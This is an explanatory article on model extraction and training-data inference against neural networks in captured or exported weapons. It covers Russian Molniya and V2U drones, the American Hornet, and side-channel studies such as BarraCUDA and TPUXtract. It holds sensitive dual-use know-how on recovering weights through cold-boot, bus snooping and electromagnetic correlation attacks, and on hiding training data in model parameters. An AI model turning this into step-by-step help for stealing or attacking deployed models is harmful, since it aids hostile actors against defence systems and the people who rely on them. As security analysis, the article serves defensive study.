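# What an enemy can learn from captured or exported military AI: model extraction and training-data inference

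## What does a weapon with onboard AI carry that is secret?

A weapon with onboard AI is a drone, missile or other munition whose own computer runs a neural network, usually to recognise objects in images from its camera or other sensor. Engineers call this computer an edge device because it processes data on the weapon instead of sending it to a distant server. The computer is often a civilian product. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026), reported finding a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer module, in Russia's S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, and took it as a possible sign of onboard AI. Three months later, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) described the same modules in several types of Russian strike weapon.

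Weapons with onboard AI routinely leave their owner's control when they crash, fail to explode, or are sold abroad, and whoever ends up with the hardware also has whatever is in its memory. Ukrainian experts have read terrain images and target types from the unencrypted computer of a Russian Molniya drone, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Some of the information on a device is in files that anyone can open. The rest is in the weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and is harder to extract.

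### Training a recognition network

A recognition network is a mathematical function, y = f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixels of an infrared image and the output y a label such as "tank". The symbol θ stands for the weights, of which there may be many millions. The network's fixed architecture determines which operations it performs, in what order, and how many weights each one uses.

To train the network, a developer gathers m examples, each an image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and searches for the weights that make the average error small:

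J(θ) = (1/m) · Σ l(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here l is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct one. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, set out the usual method of search, stochastic gradient descent. The training computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the gradient g (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short step the other way. The learning rate η sets the length of the step:

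θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gₜ

It then takes another batch and repeats, typically many thousands of times. If η stays constant, the finished weights are therefore

θ_final = θ_start − η · (g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + …)

and every term in that sum came from particular training images. The images themselves stay behind with the developer. Their combined influence goes out with the weapon, which is why someone who holds only the weights can sensibly ask what the training images were. How much of any single image survives the adding-up is an empirical matter. Other kinds of model can be far less discreet: a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, keeps some of its training records outright, as Rigaki and Garcia point out, because those records define the boundary between its classes.

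### From the training computer to the weapon

Developers normally train a model on large machines, in general-purpose software such as PyTorch, and then export it to a format that suits the weapon's computer. They often export it first to ONNX, a file format that stores the model's weights and its architecture as a graph of operations. For Nvidia hardware, they usually then compile the model with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks. Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide* to TensorRT describes a builder that compiles the model into a hardware-specific binary file, called an "engine" or "plan", and a runtime that loads and executes the file. The builder picks the fastest available routine for each layer, and the developer can store the numbers at lower precision to save time and memory.

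NVIDIA's robotics guide *Preparing Deep Learning Models for Isaac ROS* lists the conversion tool for Jetson modules as well as for ordinary computers. A developer can therefore compile the engine on the weapon's own module, and may forget to delete the ONNX file, which is much easier to read than the engine.

These files also contain metadata. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*, a plan file records the exact version of the library that built it, so anyone who finds the file can work out the earliest date it could have been built. Lightly's *Object Detection Model Export*, the documentation of a commercial training library, shows how to read the image size, normalisation statistics and class names from an ONNX file without the software that trained the model. According to documentation from Ultralytics, which makes the widely used YOLO object detectors, a loaded model exposes its task,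 numerical precision and a dictionary of the class names it can detect. The Ultralytics export routine also handles a description, an author and a version number.

The dictionary of class names is a convenience for a civilian developer, but in a weapon it is the target library, a plain-text list of the object types the system can identify. A careful developer can remove the names, since the network runs just as well when a radar is labeled only "class 7".

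The table lists what a finder might expect on a device of this kind. No single weapon need carry all of it.

| Item | What it is | How the information sits there |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers from training | In an ordinary file, but whatever they hold about the training data is implicit |
| Architecture | The network's operations and their order | Readable in an ONNX file, much less so in a compiled engine |
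| Class labels | Names of the objects the network reports | Plain text, unless the developer removed them |
| Preprocessing settings | Image size and the scaling of pixel values | Plain numbers, which hint at the sensor |
| Terrain imagery | Pictures of the ground, for navigation | Image files |
| Mission data | Route, aim point, rules for choosing a target | Files or program code |
| Logs | Records of flights, detections and faults | Files, if the software keeps any |

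Some entries are borderline, such as normalisation statistics, which are usually the average and spread of pixel values over a collection of images. If the developer computed them from the secret training set, anyone who reads those two or three numbers learns a small fact about it.

An owner can remove or reduce most of the items on this list before launch. The owner can delete logs, replace class names with numbers, and load terrain images only for the route a drone is about to fly. But the weights must stay on board in a form the computer can use, or the weapon will not work.

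### Four kinds of loss

The simplest loss is the model itself. Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or a working copy of its behaviour, without the owner's consent. Suppose a loitering munition comes down in a field and the army that finds it installs the detector in its own drones. The developer has lost an expensive piece of work, and the developer's own troops may face drones that use it. The finder could also test camouflage patterns against the detector until it no longer recognises a tank, which would harm the soldiers who relied on the weapon. Rigaki and Garcia distinguish a copy that does the task equally well from one that reproduces the original's decisions faithfully. The first is enough for arming drones, but camouflage trials need the second because they depend on finding the original's mistakes.

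Property inference reveals a fact about the training set as a whole, such as its sensor type or mix of classes. In the standard civilian example, a model trained on patient records reveals the ratio of women to men, although no field in the records stated anyone's sex. A military detector's behaviour might suggest that nearly all its training pictures of a certain air-defence radar were taken from steeply overhead, with snow on the ground. The radar's owner would then have a good idea of what took the pictures and in which season, and could hide the radar accordingly. This would harm the intelligence service that collected the pictures and every other user of the same source.

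Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The enemy must already have the record to run the test, so for most images the loss is slight. The test can do more harm when few people had access to the image. Suppose the enemy's defence ministry showed a photograph of a new launcher to a dozen officials, and later captures a drone whose network was trained on that photograph. The ministry then knows that the photograph leaked and has twelve suspects, which endangers the agent who passed it on.

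Training-data reconstruction recovers an actual training record, or a close copy of one. If the record is a satellite image of a missile base, a good enough copy shows how fine a detail the satellite can resolve and perhaps when it passed over. This harms the satellite's operator and any ally who supplied the image in confidence. Model inversion, which the literature often calls by the same name, recovers less. It produces inputs typical of what the model learned about a class, and Rigaki and Garcia note that these need not belong to the training set. They add that in classifiers such pictures are limited to classes made up of one type of object, such as the face of one person. A class that holds a single model of radar vehicle comes close to that condition, unlike a broad class such as "truck".

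A developer cannot count on one remedy for all four attacks. Overfitting, where a model does much better on its training images than on new ones, helps an attacker infer membership, but the same survey found that it makes models harder to copy through queries. Property inference works even on models that generalise well, and researchers understand its causes least.

### Where the concern arose

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons programme, briefed colleagues on leaks of this sort in 2019. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019) presented *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities: Machine Learning is a Leaky Black Box* at an AI forum in February and gave a longer version at Los Alamos in June. Their running example was a classifier for defects in optical parts, trained on a private table of data.

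They listed six ways the private training data could leak, but did not include property inference. Two of the six require malicious code in the training software. The code can compress and encrypt training records and hide them in the last digits of the model's parameters, so that a threshold of 0.323750 becomes 0.329833 and no one notices. It can also add synthetic training images whose labels encode a secret picture bit by bit, which the model later reproduces on request. The other four work on a model trained without sabotage: extracting text it memorised by accident, recovering training features, membership inference, and stealing the model to make better inferences about the data.

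Kegelmeyer and colleagues illustrated the recovery of features with a face recogniser and an attacker who knows a name but not the face. The attacker repeatedly adjusts a test image, keeping the changes that raise the score for "Philip". The score starts at 0.10, no better than for the nine other names. By the time it reaches 0.85, the image has become a representative picture of Philip. The speakers called their own remedies "distressingly shallow". Their closing advice included using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model, and inspecting finished models, though they warned that "tools are scarce" for this.

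A little earlier, in December 2018, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, had posted a draft announcement for a programme on the same subject called Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems, or SAILS. Intelligence Community News's *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* reproduces the text, which called attacks on privacy "a particularly damaging threat" because of the sensitive data in use. IARPA wanted models that would resist model inversion and membership inference while keeping their accuracy and speed. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) described a 24-month plan with four competitive rounds, covering text, face and voice models. MeriTalk's *IARPA sets proposers day session for two AI related programs* quotes the advance announcement for the 26 February proposers' day, which gave the programme's purpose as establishing "a science of security"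 for privacy weaknesses in AI systems. In IARPA's examples, an attacker reconstructs a person's face or confirms that an individual is in a dataset. The same techniques apply to a radar image, although the secret there is more likely to be how someone obtained it.

### White-box and black-box access

What an attacker can learn depends heavily on the kind of access. White-box access usually means holding the model's weights, while black-box access means only being able to feed it inputs and see its outputs. SAILS asked for defences against both. Usage varies, and the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge, including the training data, and classifies one who has the parameters but not the data as "gray-box". An army that extracts the weights from a captured drone would be a gray-box attacker under this taxonomy, because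 it lacks the training data.

Black-box access also comes in degrees. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023) distinguishes a model that returns a score for every class from a "strict" black box that returns only the most likely class. Its example is a friend-or-foe system with five classes: enemy tank, enemy truck, friendly tank, friendly truck and a bus full of schoolchildren. If the system outputs scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.00, those scores help an attacker recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. Returning only "enemy tank" protects against that, but it also keeps the operator from seeing whether the scores were in fact 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, with a 0.2 score for the bus.

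Hiding the scores helps only as long as the attacker cannot reach the weights. Anyone with the weights and architecture can run the network on another computer and print every score and intermediate value. Even an attacker who sees only a model's answers may be able to recover some of its internals. In their June 2019 talk, Kegelmeyer and colleagues described unfinished Sandia work that recovered the exact thresholds of a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, from its answers alone. Recovering the thresholds would also reveal any training records hidden in their digits.

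If a munition lands intact with its files unencrypted, the enemy has the full access to its model that white-box attacks require. NIST says these attacks rest on "very strong assumptions" and that researchers study them mainly to test the worst case. That is fair for a model on a company's server, where customers see only the answers.

### Capture compared with export

A captured weapon may be burnt, bent or in pieces, and it comes without a manual, so the captor has to work out what each chip does. But the captor has no deadline, and a laboratory can keep a module for years while it waits for better techniques. If more are captured, it can destroy one to learn how to open the next. The original owner may never find out that the attempt succeeded.

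An export customer has a much easier task than an enemy who captures the weapon. The hardware works, manuals and training courses come with it, and possession is lawful. The customer can drive its own vehicles past the sensor for months and record what the system reports. A company that runs a model on its own server can count queries and cut off a suspicious user, which is one reason extraction researchers try hard to use few queries, but nobody counts them on a foreign test range. If the seller sends software updates, the customer can also compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

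The contract can forbid the customer to open the case, and a state that depends on the seller for spare parts has reason to comply, at least while relations are good. An exported system can therefore remain a black box for a long time, even though the customer has far better equipment and more time than someone who finds one on the battlefield. The classification rules of the seller's government also help determine beforehand whether the model may leave the country at all.

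Buyers have legitimate reasons to want more access. Kegelmeyer advises anyone who takes delivery of a machine-learning system to insist on white-box access and the training data, because the supplier, or someone upstream of the supplier, could have tampered with the model. The advice is sound, but following it means the seller must hand over the two things it most wants to protect. A buyer may also lose an exported weapon to its own enemy or pass one to a third country for study, which gives working hardware and the manual to someone the seller never dealt with.

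## What have captured drones revealed so far?

Armies were taking apart captured drones well before drones carried neural networks. In December 2011 Iran captured a US RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance aircraft, and showed it on television, largely intact. The following April General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that Iranian experts had extracted its data, and quoted dates from its maintenance history as proof. Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, doubted the claim, and outsiders had no way to check it. In recent cases, too, photographs can confirm that a captor holds the hardware, but accounts of what was in its memory come from one side of a war.

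### The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed public account of anyone reading the files on an AI-guided weapon concerns the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing Russian attack drone. On 6 July 2026 about six of them flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three civilians. On 24 August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had found video cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage of this and other Molniya attacks, but no antenna through which an operator could have steered the drones.

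Officials showed the reporters two of the drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each, according to Meduza. Meduza adds that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Independent reporters have therefore seen the hardware, but the account of what the memory contained comes only from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them.

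Their account is plausible, because copying files from an unencrypted computer takes no rare skill. It also fits the pattern of attacks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that, according to local air-defence officials, Russia's autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and recruitment offices. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, but this supports the account only weakly because some of those drones may have had human pilots.

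The outlets that retold the story disagree about what the target information was, and each version would give the experts something different. Meduza reports that the experts examined the drone's code and learned which kinds of target the drone could recognise. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes code with "target templates", while DroneXL writes of "a propane-tank classifier".

A plain list of target types would tell Ukrainian examiners the least, because it would show which objects were in danger but not how the drone recognises them. A template, in the strict engineering sense, is a stored picture of the object, which the program slides across each camera frame, scoring the match at every position. Anyone who opens the file can see the picture. If a Russian developer had cut the template from a reconnaissance photograph, Ukraine would now have part of that photograph without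 having to attack a model. A trained classifier contains weights instead of pictures, and it would take the examiners effort to learn anything about the training images from them.

All three descriptions may refer to the same files. On a Jetson, a short program can load a network from a separate file, run it on each frame and act when the output matches a chosen class. Examiners who read that program would see the words "propane tank" and could accurately report finding the targets in the code without having examined the weights. According to dev.ua, the algorithms "were trained to recognize" the templates, which sounds more like classes in a neural network than stored pictures. Meduza doesn't mention a weights file, but if there was one on the unencrypted module, the examiners presumably copied it along with everything else.

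Accounts also differ on where the training images came from. DroneXL cites Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, as saying that the drone was trained in simulation to hunt its targets. If Kushnikov is right, the developers used computer renderings, and recovering them would expose little about Russian reconnaissance. Three days before the fatal strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had commented on an earlier Molniya that struck a Ukrainian facility. He wrote that Russia was using the V2U, another AI-guided drone, "to train its neural network". A network trained on V2U flights would have learned from real footage. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported that the recovered drone carried only a camera and a computer, but this hardware description doesn't show which account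 of the training is correct.

The terrain images are easier to interpret. The drone could compare them with its camera view to stay on course, so they probably show the ground along its planned route. Their sharpness, angle and season may also help identify the satellite or aircraft that took them. Meduza does not report where the images came from, and they could be ordinary commercial imagery.

### Weapons known mostly from their parts

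The published evidence on three other Russian weapons, the V2U, the Shahed MS001 and the S-71M Monochrome missile, is mostly a list of components, and DroneXL writes that "a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there". Ukrainian investigators linked all three weapons to the Jetson Orin before they found it in the Molniya.

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described the parts of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* lists a Jetson Orin, a Sony image sensor, a relay from an Irish company and a single GPS module. The agency thought the drone likely navigates by comparing its camera feed with stored pictures of the terrain. DroneXL repeated this in August 2026 but left out the "likely" and presented the terrain matching as fact.

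Accounts of the V2U also conflict over whether a person can fly it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found none of the communication components an operator would need. Defence Blog describes a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that lets an operator fly the drone over the mobile network. Russia may have removed the modem from later batches, or fitted it to only some drones. DroneXL adds that on some V2U flights a human picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch.

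CSIS based its case that the drones were fully autonomous partly on their behavior in battle. They flew through jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. An observer on the ground can record this behavior without opening a drone's computer, but it is only indirect evidence about the software.

DroneXL also argues that the Jetson points to autonomy. A drone with no antenna might be flying to preset coordinates on an old-fashioned autopilot, but it wouldn't need a Jetson for that. This is reasonable, but the drone might need the Jetson only for terrain matching, and a weapon that only navigates by camera has no target library to steal.

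The evidence on the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, is thinner. The claim that it identifies targets by itself comes from a Ukrainian military official, according to Tom's Hardware. The Tech Tribune lists its key components as a Jetson Orin, a thermal imager, a satellite receiver that resists false signals, reprogrammable chips and a radio modem. Ukrainian military intelligence examined an upgraded Shahed with an Nvidia module, but the findings reported by United24 Media concern its manufacture, with parts probably from Iran and final assembly in Russia. Still, a little can be inferred about a model from a parts list. If the MS001 recognises targets through its thermal imager, its developers almost certainly trained the network on thermal images.

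According to DroneXL, the Ukrainian agency's database entry of 12 August 2026 gives the S-71M's Jetson module a production date of March 2025, so the module took at most about 17 months to get from the factory into a missile and then into Ukrainian hands. The date could help trace the supplier, but it gives no information about the neural network, or even whether there was one. The agency published similar material on the Klyn, a newer Russian drone with AI, releasing an interactive 3D model and details of the components, RBC-Ukraine reported.

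The agency publishes these findings in its War & Sanctions database, which may explain why they focus on suppliers. An examiner who had read a weapon's target list would also have good reason to keep that secret, because Russia could change the list if it found out. Examiners may therefore have read some of the software even though these reports don't mention it.

Forensic examiners have routine ways to get at a drone's software, which *Методологія апаратного реїнжинірингу та криміналістичного аналізу обчислювальних платформ* (Палагін, Гончаров and Пташкін, 2026) outlines for Ukrainian investigators. Attack drones lack a conventional flight recorder, so examiners remove memory chips from the board or connect through debugging ports. They X-ray circuit boards to trace hidden connections and search the firmware for code that transmits data. Some drones also carry a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist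 computer. On these, examiners search the Linux file system and read the Python scripts that control the modems.

Examiners do this to identify suppliers, learn how the enemy programs missions, and adapt jammers and air defences. The outline does not mention neural networks, but a Jetson usually runs Linux too, and the same search of its files would find a readable model if the owner had left one there. A technique that works on one Jetson, including the side-channel attacks that researchers have tried on these modules, may also work on the next weapon that uses one.

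### The Hornet

The Hornet is an American attack drone that Ukraine uses heavily against Russian supply traffic. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, also developed its AI guidance. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them using AI guidance and targeting. The figures come from a single unnamed defence source, who confirmed them on 2 September.

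That is about 110 launches a day. Nobody has published the share that lands intact, but if it were one in a hundred, Russia could have collected about a hundred largely intact drones in those three months. The manufacturer has to assume that Russia holds intact computers, even though the drone has a self-destruct mode. The US Army has to assume the same, because its soldiers began training on the Hornet in May 2026.

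By that month Russia already had many remains to study. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) compiles what Russian examiners and open sources had reported. The drone has one camera facing forward and another facing down, and it typically acquires a target from 300 to 500 metres away. When its software identifies objects, the operator sees prompts with their types and chooses which to attack. Those prompts suggest that the type names are stored somewhere in the system, but not necessarily on the drone. The drone could transmit only "class 7", which the operator's screen would then display as a name.

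The drone's behavior may reveal part of its target list. Shumlianskyi notes that the Hornet prioritizes military equipment and vehicles but in some cases switched targets and attacked infantry, which suggests that mobile fire teams may also be on the list. The drone also reportedly missed when its automatic lock-on failed to account for small obstacles. Russian troops under attack could learn about both the targeting and the misses without recovering any of the drone's chips.

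In May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported that Russia had captured and disassembled a Hornet but did not, at least at that point, have the software that makes it work. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which relayed the report, does not explain the basis for this claim. Russia might have lacked the software because the drone's memory was encrypted, erased or smashed. Or it might have had the files but been unable to run them on a copy of the drone, in which case it could still have studied them for secrets.

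Most of the later Russian statements come from Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone developer. In June he explained that jamming had so little effect on the Hornet because the drone uses optical odometry, working out how far it has flown by tracking the ground below (Lenta.ru, *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ*, 2026). An engineer could infer this from the downward camera and the drone's behaviour under jamming.

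In October Kuzyakin went further and dismissed the idea that the Hornet had "smart AI". Kuzyakin said the drone flies a set distance to a road, turns along it and switches on a recognition system that looks for the types of object entered in its database. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) presented this as the end of a myth, but the description also fits a neural network with a fixed target library. A detector trained on ten classes of vehicle looks only for those ten, and a layman could well call the list of classes a database. Kuzyakin's description does not establish whether the Hornet compares stored templates or runs a trained model, or show that anyone had read its files.

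Kuzyakin made the boldest claim on 6 December 2026, when he told the Russian state news agency TASS that engineers had opened up the Hornet's "brains". The fullest version is in Миронов (2026), *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, on the state broadcaster's news site. In this account, the engineers put the computer into a "cybernetic sleep" in which it flew simulated missions, finding and destroying targets, until the engineers understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said they had used neural-network hacking algorithms and a virtual flight system, and had gained access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used.

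The simulated flight is the most believable part. Drone engineers routinely connect a flight computer to a simulator that supplies false camera images and sensor readings, then watch how the software responds. A captor with a working module could do the same, showing it a truck, a truck under netting and an empty road, and recording which of them it attacked. This is black-box access, which does not require reading the weights. Encrypted storage alone would not prevent it if the module decrypts its own files at startup. Such tests are also well suited to finding a detector's mistakes, and Kuzyakin expressed interest in the American developers' mistakes, according to Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026).

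The claim about data is much harder to assess. Миронов writes of "data libraries", while Life.ru lists protocols, libraries and "data arrays". Either phrase could cover maps, lists of target types, message formats or ordinary software libraries. A drone has no need to carry its training images, and nothing in either article suggests that this one did. The phrase "neural-network hacking algorithms" is too vague to interpret.

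Kuzyakin's firm competes with the Hornet's maker, and Russia has an obvious interest in persuading Ukraine that the drone is no longer secret. Neither article includes a file name, a screenshot or a list of targets, and the picture at the top of Life.ru's story is a Getty photograph. Neither includes a response from Ukraine or Perennial Autonomy, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere that day. Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) reported a prediction by Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, that the hack would allow Russia to copy US technology, but he was relying on the same claim. A similar claim had appeared in July, when RuNews24.ru's *Вскрытие «Хорнета» шокировало* (2026) reported that specialists had used electronic warfare to bring down a Hornet undamaged and were shocked by its algorithms.

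The December claim is consistent with the May report, since Russia had seven months and thousands more launches in which to obtain a working computer. Ukraine is probably safest assuming that Russia can run the Hornet's software and treating the rest as unproven.

Even if Kuzyakin's account is entirely true, it describes engineers who ran a captured system and read some of its data. The Ukrainians who examined the Molniya read files. No public case found so far shows anyone recovering training images from a drone's model weights. A captor who had done so would have little reason to announce it, so almost all the evidence on whether it can be done comes from laboratories.

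## How can the weights be recovered from a device in enemy hands?

A captor can copy the weights from the device's storage, read them from its memory while it runs, work them out from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, or imitate the network by recording its answers. Copying unencrypted files takes ordinary computer skills. Working from emissions takes a laboratory, and researchers have so far recovered only small parts of a realistic network that way. Recording answers is simpler to set up, but it usually produces an imitation of the network instead of the weights themselves.

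| Route | What the captor needs | What comes out | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading storage | The storage chip, or a module that still starts | Exact weights, usually with the architecture | Encryption, erasure, destruction |
| Reading memory | A working device that decrypts its own files | Exact weights, sometimes without a clear architecture | Encrypted memory, erasure when someone opens the case |
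| Measuring emissions for the architecture | A working device and an identical one to practise on | Types and sizes of the layers | Shielding, added noise, dummy operations |
| Measuring emissions for the weights | The same, plus the architecture, known or chosen inputs and a lot of computing | Exact weights, so far only from the first layers | Shuffling or disguising the calculations |
| Recording answers | A working device and many inputs | An imitation, or exact weights if the network is small | Less detailed answers, limits on use |

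### Files and memory

If the storage is unencrypted, as Ukrainian experts reported of the Molniya, the captor can copy the model file and get every weight exactly as the weapon uses it. Even if the file is a compiled engine, the captor can run it on another module of the same type without understanding it, and Jetson modules are on general sale.

Encrypting the storage prevents an attacker from simply copying the weights. But a drone that starts up with no operator present must be able to decrypt its own files, and the weights then normally pass through its working memory in readable form. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker cuts the power, restarts the device with different software and reads what is left in the memory chips, which lose their contents gradually. In bus snooping, the attacker intercepts data as it travels between the processor and the memory.

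Few attacks of this kind on neural networks have been published. The three described here had mixed results, and none targeted a Jetson. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists one cold-boot attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small plug-in accelerator. It recovered weights and the general layout of the network, but not the type of each layer, so the attacker still had many possible architectures to try. On an Nvidia K40, a data-centre card, researchers combined bus snooping with electromagnetic measurements but obtained only the layout. A third attack, on a reprogrammable chip, used the pattern and timing of memory accesses to find the network's structure and which of its weights were zero. Encrypting the memory's contents would not necessarily hide that pattern.

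### Recovering the architecture from emissions

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation that varies with the data being processed. Transistors draw current when they switch, and the changing current creates an electromagnetic field that a small probe can pick up. Cryptographers have used such traces since the 1990s to extract secret keys from smartcards. In a neural network, the overall shape of the signal mostly reflects the architecture, and the weights cause much finer variations.

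Well-known architectures are easy to tell apart on a Jetson Nano, an older and smaller relative of the Orin. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) recorded 15 popular image-recognition networks and trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier identified the architecture correctly 99% of the time from a single inference (one pass of an input through the network), even though the test networks had new weights.

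The classifier cannot recognise an architecture that is missing from its list. All 15 architectures on the list were image classifiers, so a captor would have to add YOLO and other detectors, which would be tedious but not difficult. The group also used the same device for practice and attack, which made the task easier than it would be with a captured module.

*TPUXtract* doesn't need the list. Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks. They recorded the target network as it ran, then ran about 5,500 possible first layers on the chip and compared each recording with the target's. They took the best match as the first layer, then repeated the process for each remaining layer. Testing the first two layers together would have meant trying about 25 million combinations.

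Each layer took about three hours. At that rate, the smallest of the 18 networks the group tested, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, about a month. On average the group recovered 99.91% of the settings, and the errors were small. In one network, for example, the method counted 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. The method assumed that the attacker could load other models onto the device and guess certain connections between layers.

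The paper lists among its limitations that the attack does not recover the weights. The university's press release, *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models* (Shipman, 2024), overstated the result. It reported that the technique recreated "a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy" and quoted Kurian as saying that the team had "effectively made a copy". The 99.91% measures how many layer settings the team got right, not how often a copy would give the same answers as the original. Someone who has only the architecture has an untrained network and would need their own pictures of tanks and radars to train it.

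The architecture is still useful to an enemy, because the size of the last layer often shows how many object types are in the target library, and recovering the weights from emissions requires knowing the architecture first. Some weapons run their networks on reprogrammable chips instead. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to recover the hardware configuration of one family of these designs.

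### How BarraCUDA recovers weights

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to extract a network's weights from the emissions of a graphics processor. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which belongs to the same family as the modules in the Molniya. They assumed that the software had no flaws to exploit, but that the attacker knew the architecture and could open the device, place a probe near the chip and record as many inferences as necessary. The attacker also had a second, identical module, and ran the same architecture on it with weights they chose, to learn when each weight affects the signal.

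The attack exploits the way a processor calculates a convolution, the basic operation of most image-recognition networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The processor cannot do this in one step, so it keeps a running total, or partial sum:

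sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

The attacker knows the input xⱼ. If the attacker also knows the previous total, the only unknown is wⱼ, and trying every possible value is practical.

To test a guess, the attacker predicts how strong the emission should be. When the chip overwrites the old total with the new one, some of the stored bits change, and the signal tends to be stronger when more of them change. Suppose the total so far is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the attacker wants to know whether the next weight is 1 or 3:

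| Input | New total if the weight is 1 | Bits that change | New total if the weight is 3 | Bits that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (0110) | 2 | 8 (1000) | 3 |
| 2 | 7 (0111) | 1 | 11 (1011) | 3 |
| 3 | 8 (1000) | 3 | 14 (1110) | 3 |

If the signal is weakest for an input of 2 and strongest for an input of 3, the weight is probably 1. On a real chip, other activity almost drowns out these differences, so the attacker makes hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings with different inputs. The attacker then calculates the correlation between the predicted and measured signals for each candidate weight. With enough recordings, the correct value stands out. The attacker adds it to the values already known and moves on to the next weight.

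The difficulty depends on how the developer stored the weights. In the 16-bit floating-point format (FP16), each partial sum depends on one new weight, and the attacker only has to know the inputs. The group considered values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates. An 8-bit integer (INT8) has only 256 possible values, but the chip multiplies four weights by four inputs in a single instruction and adds all four products to the total at once. To isolate one weight, the attacker must set the other three inputs to zero, which requires control over the network's inputs. A captor could get that control by connecting a computer in place of the drone's camera.

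The target was EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier, with random weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | FP16 | INT8 |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to recover one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers recovered | First two | First |
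| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so the group recovered roughly 0.2% of them on the Nano and 0.006% on the Orin Nano. In a separate test on the Orin Nano, the group recovered weights from a dense layer, in which every node receives every input.

The group stopped at the first INT8 layer because of the computing that later layers would require. It had used a single-channel input there, like a greyscale image, so that each partial sum depended on one weight. In later layers the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The biases, constants that the network adds after each convolution, were just as hard to guess because this software stores them as 32-bit numbers.

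Horvath and colleagues suggest two ways around the four-weight problem. The attacker could keep only recordings in which the unwanted inputs were zero. Zeros are fairly common because many networks turn every negative value into zero between layers. Or the attacker could design images that make the unwanted inputs zero, though the group had not established whether this works deep inside a network. The group judged full extraction to be "beyond our capabilities but not beyond a well-founded commercial or state attacker".

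Other programs running on the graphics processor would add noise, and a drone's computer may well be navigating while it looks for targets. The group expected this to matter less on small processors, which a neural network can keep fully occupied. Nvidia keeps TensorRT's source code private, but the researchers worked out the relevant calculations from the compiled program. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, cites the result as evidence that closed commercial platforms are vulnerable. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which is hard to do once a drone has come down behind enemy lines.

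### A faster attack on the Orin Nano

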